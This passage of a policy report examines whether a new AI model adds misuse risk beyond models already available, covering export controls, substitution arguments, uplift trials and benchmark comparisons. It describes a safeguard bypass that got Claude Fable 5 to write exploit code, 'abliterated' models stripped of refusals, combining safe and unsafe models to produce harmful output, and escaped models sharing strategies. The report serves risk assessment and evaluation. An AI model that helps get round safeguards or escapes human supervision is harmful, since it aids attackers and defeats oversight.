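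Two model releases from 2026 show how such an exception might have worked. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged it comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model about six months older. Closed models clearly weaker than GLM-5.2 would have needed no license. In July another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights. Publication would have exempted Fable 5 too if officials had compared the models on coding alone, but perhaps not if they had used biology or an average of many tests.

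Because the control didn't apply to open weights, an American company would have needed a license to send a powerful closed model to some foreign customers, but not to publish the same weights for everyone. Publication would also have raised the threshold above which other companies' closed models needed a license. Breaker would have needed no license if its developer had published its weights, or if it had been weaker overall than the best open model, even though it was especially good at attacking power grids. Ledger would have needed one if it was closed and more powerful than any open model, even though everyone considered it safe.

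None of this was tested. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that week the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported this as a rescission, though the department had not yet legally rescinded the rule. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the formal rescission came in an interim rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026. The interim rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, which BIS expected three days later. It concerns foreign access to advanced chips, but it should also end the control on model weights along with the rest of the 2025 framework.

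The government has meanwhile restricted particular models without a general standard. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to make Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 available to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The National Law Review article reports that the order came in an unpublished letter and that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

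Unlike the other laws here, a restriction like this can respond quickly to a single dangerous model. But without a published standard, a developer can't know in advance whether a comparable model from China would count in its favor. Officials could mistakenly restrict a safe model or overlook a dangerous one, and outsiders would have no stated baseline to check the decision against.

### The designs side by side

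In the table, the American state laws use their baseline only for information, and the export rule's baseline is the one it reportedly used.

| Law | Baseline | What counts as available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A world without foundation models | Public information in a substantially similar form | The developer first; a court if the Attorney General sues |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first, under a state office's supervision |
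| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first; outside auditors check its compliance from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The most advanced general-purpose models, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | Availability to attackers plays no part in the definition | The European Commission |
| EU code, lighter evaluation | A reference model with acceptable risks | Models that the company knows well enough to compare | The company first, subject to review by the EU's AI Office |
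| EU code, security exemption | Any more capable open-weight model | Weights that anyone can download | The company first, subject to review by the AI Office |
| US export rule of 2025, never enforced | The best open-weight model | Published weights | BIS |

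## When another model really is a substitute

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied partly by pointing to other models. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The researchers got the model to identify certain software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and claims that other public models can find them without a bypass. The company later named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit, according to NDTV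 Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

The argument that attackers could have used another model has six premises, and a new model adds nothing to the risk of misuse only if all six are true. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a table in which they judge three of them: awareness, switching costs and complementary models. For the table, they assume that the new model and the other model are equally capable. In the accompanying text, they discuss how hard it is to check this and to compare safeguards, but not whether the other model will stay available.

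| Premise | GovAI's verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The other model is as capable at this task | Hard to verify | Public information about rivals' models is incomplete |
| Its safeguards are no stronger in practice | Hard to verify | Some safeguards are secret or invisible to testers |
| Attackers know of it | Questionable | They may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one |
| They can switch to it cheaply | Questionable | Some models are difficult to run |
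| The two together give no more help than either alone | Unlikely | Models have different strengths |
| It will stay available | Not considered | Its developer may repair or withdraw it |

If each of the six premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. A premise can also fail partly. If most attackers know of the other model but a few don't, the new model adds some risk, though less than it would if the other model didn't exist.

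### Equal abilities and equally weak safeguards

Another model is a substitute only if it is equally capable at the task that matters, and a company often has little evidence of how capable a rival's model is. Williams and colleagues warn that published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that aren't comparable with the company's own. Companies can get better evidence by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

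A developer also has to know its own model well. A single dangerous answer is enough to show that a rival's model is dangerous, but to show that its own model is no worse, the developer has to rule out abilities that nobody has found yet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

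Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 was good evidence that the other models could find the particular vulnerabilities in the demonstration, but it doesn't prove that they could do everything an attacker might do with the same bypass. Anthropic also reported that the bypass did not expose the stronger abilities of Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. That would answer much of the concern, although the evidence came from the company's own tests.

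Safeguards are harder to compare than abilities. Companies keep some of them confidential, and two different methods may protect equally well. A safeguard may also take effect after the model has answered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A tester who got a dangerous answer from a closed model might conclude that it had no working safeguards, even though an attacker who got the same answer might lose the account and be contacted by the police.

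The comparison is simpler for open-weight models, because it is safest to assume that a determined attacker can remove all the safeguards. Many people have already done so and shared the results. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under the search term "abliterated", which means altered so that the model stops refusing requests.

A company will think its own safeguards matter less than they do if it overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure could make both mistakes more likely, since safeguards take time and money. This is a good reason to distrust a company's claim that another model is a substitute for its own when nobody outside the company has checked it.

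### What attackers know and can use

An attacker can't switch to a model he has never heard of. Williams and colleagues suggest that bad actors may not know which model is most dangerous, and may use a better-known but less capable one. If the developer of the better-known model then weakens its safeguards, these attackers get help they would not otherwise have found.

Switching models may also be difficult, though Williams and colleagues think it is probably easy in most cases and that moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder. Running a large open-weight model requires powerful chips and someone who can set it up, whereas using a closed model requires only a web browser. Companies that host open models online reduce this difficulty, but they may monitor their customers.

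These obstacles matter more to some attackers than to others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A state weapons program with its own computers can probably use any open-weight model. A lone attacker with a laptop and little time may use whatever chatbot is already on his phone. Two models can therefore be substitutes for the state program but not for the lone attacker.

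The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Ten people a year attempt an attack that kills 1,000 people if it succeeds, and either model A or model B raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. Suppose that A is already available without safeguards, but only six of the ten attackers know about it and can run it. B is a famous chatbot whose safeguards currently work. Expected deaths are:

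(6 × 3% + 4 × 1%) × 1,000 = 220 a year

If B's developer removes its safeguards, all ten attackers have a 3% chance, and expected deaths rise to 300. B adds 80 deaths a year, even though A is just as capable and has no safeguards. (This ignores the small gain from using both.) More generally, if a fraction *k* of attackers can already use A, then B adds (1 − *k*) × 200 deaths, which is zero only if *k* is 1.

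Ignorance is not dependable protection, however. News of a dangerous model can spread quickly, and other people can package it so that it's easier to run. For an open-weight model, *k* will therefore tend to rise with time, so a claim of substitution may be false on the day the model comes out and nearly true two years later.

### Models that do more together

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, like butter and margarine, and complements if having one makes the other more useful, like a printer and ink. Two AI models can be substitutes or complements.

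Suppose the attack in the example has two steps, design and production, and an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Models A and B each raise the chance of completing the design to 30%. A third model, C, doesn't help with the design but raises the chance of completing production to 30%.

| Models available (invented example) | Design | Production | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year, R(S) |
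|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| A | 30% | 10% | 3% | 300 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% | 300 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3% | 300 |
| A and B | 31% | 10% | 3.1% | 310 |
| A and C | 30% | 30% | 9% | 900 |

If A is already available, releasing B adds 10 deaths a year and releasing C adds 600. The three models look equally dangerous when tested one at a time, since each triples the attacker's chance of success. C's developer could truthfully tell the public that a model with the same overall score was already available, even though releasing C would triple the number of deaths.

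The following sum measures how any model X combines with A:

R(A and X) − R(A) − R(X) + R(none)

If the result is zero, the effects of the two models add up. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and if it is positive, they are complements. For B the result is 310 − 300 − 300 + 100, or −190. For C it is 900 − 300 − 300 + 100, or +400. Calculating the result requires testing the two models together.

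*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that real models can be complements. The tasks it studied combined difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. A capable model with good safeguards will do the innocent part, because there is nothing in it to refuse, and a weaker model without such safeguards will do the malicious part. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either did alone. The models came from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems, but attackers today can still use both strong models with safeguards and weaker ones without. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) also describes frontier and open-weight models as more dangerous in combination.

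This result undermines two common defenses of a release. The developer of the strong model can say that it refuses malicious requests, and the developer of the weak model can say that better models exist. Both claims can be true, and an attacker may still succeed by using both models when neither would have been enough alone.

Contributing to such a combination doesn't always make the strong model hazardous. The innocent part of the work may be ordinary programming, and then the model has provided only a general productivity gain. Such combinations matter mainly for how models are tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends evaluating how models interact, because tests of single models may understate the risk. A developer can't try every combination, but it could at least test a new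 model alongside the open-weight model most useful to attackers.

### A closed model can disappear

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on June 12, the day the government's order arrived. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, a separate AI system that checks users' requests. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of test cases and sends those requests to an older model.

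Suppose another developer had published an equally capable open-weight model on June 11, arguing that attackers could already get the same help from Fable 5. The argument would have been correct for about a day. Fable 5 then became unavailable for almost three weeks and came back without the weakness, while the open-weight model would have remained available.

Because of this difference, the Berkeley paper recommends against judging a new model only by comparing it with other available models. For open releases, it also suggests leaving a margin, such as a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. "Halfway" is a rough guess, but some margin makes sense when a developer can't correct a mistake.

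To see the size of the effect, suppose that attackers can get around the safeguards of a closed model for three months, after which its developer fixes the problem permanently. While they can use it, expected deaths run at 300 a year, and afterwards they return to 100. Over five years, that comes to:

0.25 × 300 + 4.75 × 100 = 550 deaths

If somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model at the start, expected deaths are 300 in each of the five years, or 1,500 in total. The open release's marginal risk is zero on its first day and 950 expected deaths over five years.

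If the open-weight model is released first, an equally capable closed model adds little hazard for as long as attackers can use the open one. The substitution argument works best in this case, provided that the open-weight model is at least as good at every dangerous step, attackers know about it and can run it, and the closed model doesn't complement it.

If both models are closed and both have weak safeguards, each developer can say that fixing its own model would achieve nothing, because attackers would move to the other. Each is right about the immediate effect. But if both rely on this excuse, attackers keep the access they would lose if both developers fixed their models. Mowshowitz's example of Acme and Zenith raised the same problem about legal responsibility.

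An open-weight model remains available permanently, but it may become less useful to attackers over time. A model that is good at finding flaws in the software of 2026 will help them less once companies have used similar models to find and repair those flaws. Advice on growing a virus will probably stay useful for longer, because human biology can't be patched the way software can.

### "Somebody will release it anyway"

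Developers can also make the argument about a model that doesn't exist yet. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says supporters of open models argue that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, so good people should have it to defend themselves. If this is right, a developer who holds back an open release only delays the harm.

A delay still has value. In the five-year example, suppose another company would publish an equally capable open-weight model after one year anyway. Without the first release, expected deaths would be 75 in the three months before the repair, 75 in the nine months after it, and 1,200 in the remaining four years, for a total of 1,350. The first release would raise this to 1,500. Its marginal risk is therefore 150 deaths, compared with 950 if nobody else would publish such a model.

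The figure depends heavily on a forecast of what a competitor will do, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to make that forecast pessimistic. The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, both predictions will look correct, even if each would have held back had it expected the other to hold back.

The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. The essay estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that the closed models, if well behaved, can use that time to warn people and plan a response to dangerous open models. Its author is still neutral on open weights, partly because he expects governments to act after the first serious incidents. That position is reasonable if the first incidents are small, but the essay concedes that AI might make bioterrorism far more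 effective before anybody attempts a minor attack.

### Harms that nobody looks for

The argument so far concerns attackers, who look for the most helpful model they can get. It is much weaker for accidents, such as harm from bad medical advice, because people don't seek out the least reliable chatbot. Most use one that is popular, convenient or already on their phone.

Suppose a small chatbot with poor safeguards has 50 million users and seriously harms two people per million users each year, or 100 people. A larger rival has 200 million users and better safeguards, so it harms 0.2 people per million, or 40 people, which brings the total to 140. The worse chatbot's existence does not protect the larger company's users, so if the larger company lowers its safeguards to match the smaller one's, its chatbot will harm 400 people a year instead of 40, and the total will rise to 500.

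For bad health advice, assistance with suicide and harm to users' mental health, Williams and colleagues likewise say that total harm stays the same only if a company can lower its safeguards without exposing more people to a risky model. For example, if a new chatbot took all its users from an equally bad one, the number of people harmed would not change. Williams and colleagues think some broader social harms, which arise when AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with the number of risky models in use.

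The argument is weaker still for loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human supervision. No attacker chooses which model will escape, so each additional model is another chance of failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and point out that two such models could double the probability. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* models fails is:

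1 − 0.99^*n*

This is 1.99% for two models, 9.6% for ten and about 50% for 69.

But failures may not be independent. Companies often use similar training methods, so their models may share flaws. In the extreme case, a shared flaw gives both models the same 1% chance of failing together, and adding the second model leaves the probability of failure at 1%. But if they fail, two models escape instead of one. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code and strategies. The harm might then be more than twice as great.

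A company could reply that its new model will replace an older one instead of running beside it. That reply would be fair if the older model actually went out of service. The risk depends on how many risky systems are operating and how much access they have, so a hundred busy copies of one model may add much more risk than a second model that stays idle, which adds little.

### An official test of availability elsewhere

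US export law has a formal procedure for deciding whether a restriction is pointless because foreign buyers can get the same thing from someone else. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the procedure for items the government controls for national security reasons. Most of the text dates from 1996, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It deals with many of the same questions as this report, though it wasn't written with AI models in mind.

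An exporter can ask BIS to remove a control, or to reconsider its refusal of an export license, by submitting evidence that the item is available abroad. The evidence can include sales receipts, shipping documents, operating manuals, samples of the foreign item and eyewitness reports. If the evidence justifies an assessment, BIS announces the assessment and consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide whether the case meets all four criteria.

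| Criterion | Meaning for ordinary goods | Nearest equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from another country | Attackers can download the other model, or get dangerous help from it online |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The regulator has no power to restrict the other model too |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective | Attackers have the weights and enough chips to run them |
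| Comparable quality | The items are alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the control | The other model is as good at each dangerous task, and will last as long |

Availability in fact applies well to AI models, because it concerns what buyers can actually obtain. For many countries, the rules ordinarily don't count an item as available if it comes only from a cooperating government that requires a similar license. Similarly, a closed model with working safeguards shouldn't count as available to attackers merely because it exists.

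The criterion of comparable quality also applies well to AI models. Because it includes anything else relevant to the control, it would require comparing models on the dangerous ability itself, so a good leaderboard average would not be enough. "Service life" is close to the premise missing from GovAI's table, since an open-weight model lasts indefinitely and a closed one may not.

Software differs from machinery most in how much one source can supply. A foreign factory may not make enough machine tools for an army, but everybody can use copies of a single published model. The scarce resource is the computing power to run them. An attacker who wants a few answers about chemistry may need only one rented computer, while someone who wants thousands of copies hacking at once needs a data center.

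The requirement for a non-US source prevents two American companies from each excusing itself by pointing to the other, since the government can restrict both. If the government had applied this procedure to Anthropic's argument about Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would not have counted, because both are American. Only Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could have counted. The same principle applies to a company's own decisions, since it can withdraw its older models but not a rival's. Its older models are therefore a poor excuse for releasing an equally dangerous new one.

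The procedure also bars cumulative increases, so an exporter whose license application has failed can't use it to supply a country in small amounts that would together defeat the control. However, the criteria don't cover whether two items would be more useful together than apart. A regulator that adapted them for AI would have to add that test, or a model like C could pass because A already existed.

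Even when an item meets all four criteria, the President can keep the control in place for six months, and for up to a year more if negotiations are making progress. During that time, the government has to negotiate with the supplying country to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, the control ends. Such talks could succeed for a closed foreign model, because its developer can still improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an agreement could cover only the next model.

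BIS can also reconsider its decision if a foreign supply ends, and the Secretary can restore the control. That works for machine tools that haven't shipped yet and for a closed model that its developer can still switch off. But if an American open-weight model was published because a foreign closed model was available at the time, restoring the control would not recall copies already downloaded.

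## Measuring what one model adds to the others

A regulator applying the comparable-quality criterion to AI would need evidence that two models are equally useful for the same dangerous task. Researchers can get this evidence by running a trial in which only some people have the model, giving several models the same tests, or breaking an attack down into numbers and estimating how the model changes each one.

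### A trial with beginners

A trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers decide at random which volunteers get the AI, because people who choose to use it may already differ in skill or determination from those who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The trial had five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one. The volunteers got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant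 ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked all known language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

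The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

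The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI gave beginners no help.

The individual tasks are more informative. With AI, 68.8% of volunteers succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

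Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They added this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, and it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help, and probably did not triple their chance of success at a typical task.

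A real attacker might gain more or less from AI than the volunteers in the trial did. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, but the volunteers were not expert users of AI. Two-fifths of those who had AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

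### A control group that has AI too

The AI group could use models from three companies, so the estimate of 1.4 measures what frontier AI as a whole added beyond the internet, not the marginal risk of any one model. If the researchers had removed one company's models, the volunteers could have used another's.

A trial that measures what a single new model adds needs to give the control group AI as well. If Heron's developer ran such a trial, the control group would get the internet and the best open-weight model, and the other group would get both of these and Heron. In the earlier example, the success rates would be 22% and 30%, so the trial would need to detect a difference of 8 points instead of the 20 points between Heron and a search engine. The second group has to keep the open-weight model because attackers would keep it too. Without it, the trial would test Heron as a replacement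 and miss any help that the two models give only in combination.

Smaller differences require much larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 30% requires about 59 people per group. If the rates are 22% and 30%, it requires about 468 per group, or more than 930 in total, six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The need for such large samples may be the main practical reason developers rarely measure marginal risk with human volunteers.

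A trial could also have three groups: one with no AI, one with existing AI, and one with existing AI plus the new model. It would show both what AI has already changed and what the new model would change, although it would cost even more.

Researchers must also decide whether to give the control group the best existing model or let its members choose their own. If they provide the model, they assume that every attacker would know of it and could run it, so they may underestimate what a famous and convenient new model adds. If they let people choose, they measure the new model's effect against people's current habits, which may change soon after the trial.

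### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In side-by-side testing, researchers give several models the same questions and compare the scores. Most developers compare models this way because it takes days or weeks and needs no volunteers. OpenAI did it before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and computing power worth at least a million dollars. To estimate what such an attacker could get out of the model, they removed its refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

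| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
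| Average of four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access | About the same |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* found that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model, which seems to conflict with the first row. The lower score is probably for a version without the extra training in biology.

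OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The first three rows support this. The fourth fits less well, because gpt-oss beat the three open-weight models on that test even before OpenAI tuned it. The test had only 52 questions, so the lead must have been fairly large to be statistically significant. PhD scientists wrote the questions from protocols they had used themselves, and emphasized hands-on knowledge that a beginner is likely to lack. That knowledge might matter more to an attacker than what the other tests measure.

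Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, and every version of gpt-oss scored lower. The study therefore shows that gpt-oss was behind the closed frontier, but not how much it added to the open-weight models that attackers could already download. No model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints, so that test also can't show which model was closest to succeeding.

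### When only one model is tuned

OpenAI tuned gpt-oss for its worst case but tested the other open-weight models without tuning them in the same way. To see how this affects the result, consider invented scores for a new model and an existing one:

| Model (invented example) | As released | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 | 60 |
| Existing model | 55 | 63 |

A study like OpenAI's would compare 60 with 55 and report that the new model is 5 points ahead. But an attacker who can tune one open-weight model can tune the other, so the relevant comparison is 60 with 63, which puts the new model 3 points behind. The study overstates the margin by 8 points, exactly the amount that the existing model would have gained from tuning:

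reported margin = true margin + the existing model's gain from tuning

As long as tuning helps the existing model, the bias makes the new model look more dangerous by comparison than it is. This strengthens a conclusion that the new model adds little, because a fair comparison would have shown an even smaller margin, but it would weaken a conclusion that the model adds a lot. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own study.

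The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not get, as an upper limit on what an attacker might achieve by jailbreaking the public version. If attackers get less than that, gpt-oss adds more to what they can do than the scores suggest. The scores measure how far gpt-oss is from the best closed models, but they are a poor guide to what attackers would gain from its release.

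Unequal tuning also makes existing models look less dangerous than they are. In the invented example, a regulator who read only the study would think the best model already available scores 55, when a capable attacker could raise its score to 63. A study can therefore exaggerate the difference between two models while underestimating how dangerous both are.

Handling refusals unequally can distort a comparison even more. On the test that asked for long answers about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers from the other models. Anyone who compared those scores directly would have wrongly concluded that gpt-oss had no dangerous knowledge. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, a fair comparison has to remove them from every open-weight model it includes.

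### GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier

After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, several organizations compared it with closed models, mainly to learn how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed ones. That lag indicates how long defenders have before attackers can download similar abilities.

In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models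 it had tested in 2025.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the study tested only hacking.

The comparison did record costs, which most others leave out. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's open-weight model.

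The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached similar conclusions in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but only similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The apparent size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
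| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

All four models score within about five points of one another on the science questions, because the test is too easy to separate them. But on the browser attacks, Mythos Preview scores more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. A developer who judged by general knowledge could claim that publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would add almost nothing to what GLM-5.2 already makes available.

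The assessment also suggests caution about developers' own comparisons. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the software-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A model can score well on a public test because its developer trained it on similar problems, or even the same ones.

For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left the refusals trained into every model. It did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference to the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten browser-attack tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. In biology, CAISI measured how often the models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.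 GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, which shows that its safeguards are weaker but not that its advice would work.

The nonprofit SaferAI tested both hacking and biology and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. For an attacker who can't get around those refusals, Opus 4.7 is less useful than GLM-5.2, even if it is the more capable model. The unfinished test is therefore some evidence of what attackers can use, but it can't show how far apart the two models are in hacking ability.

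Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model's overall hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in two sets that required long sequences of steps. It often completed the early stages but failed to finish the attack.

None of these results shows GLM-5.2's marginal risk, because an attacker in June could already download DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a rough comparison using CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the hacking puzzles and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about 32%, although CAISI had estimated the DeepSeek score from only part of the test.

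### Inkling and Beam

Thinking Machines faced the more usual question of whether to publish a model when similar ones were already public. It released Inkling and a smaller version on July 15, 2026, and says it based the decision mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company ran its own tests and hired four outside organizations, one of which, FAR.AI, examined weapons and hacking. The company also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on them. It concluded that the models were comparable to existing open-weight models and that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk.

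The tests are sensible, but outsiders can't check the conclusion because the company published no scores for weapons or hacking and did not name the models it compared against on those subjects. Its worst-case versions also seem to have been a less demanding test than OpenAI's, since the company describes training them to stop refusing but not to get better at biology or hacking.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for ordinary work. Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of command-line work, and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A model that far behind in general computer work is unlikely to be ahead in hacking. The scores are weaker evidence about biology, because the two models were only about two points apart on graduate-level science questions.

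Inkling also accepts speech and images. The model card lists audio scores for Inkling and for the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for none of the other open-weight models. Spoken advice could help a beginner whose hands are busy in a laboratory, and there may have been no good open-weight model to compare Inkling with on this ability. Thinking Machines says it considered whether accepting several kinds of input would make harmful abilities easier to use.

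The company used a different baseline for the risk that Inkling might escape human control, and it found the model well below the public frontier models. A reader who saw only the overall verdict could easily miss the change of baseline.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more open about its baseline, naming the twelve open models it compares with Beam, including Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Each model got three attempts at every question. In several of the biology tests, the evaluators recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of ability.

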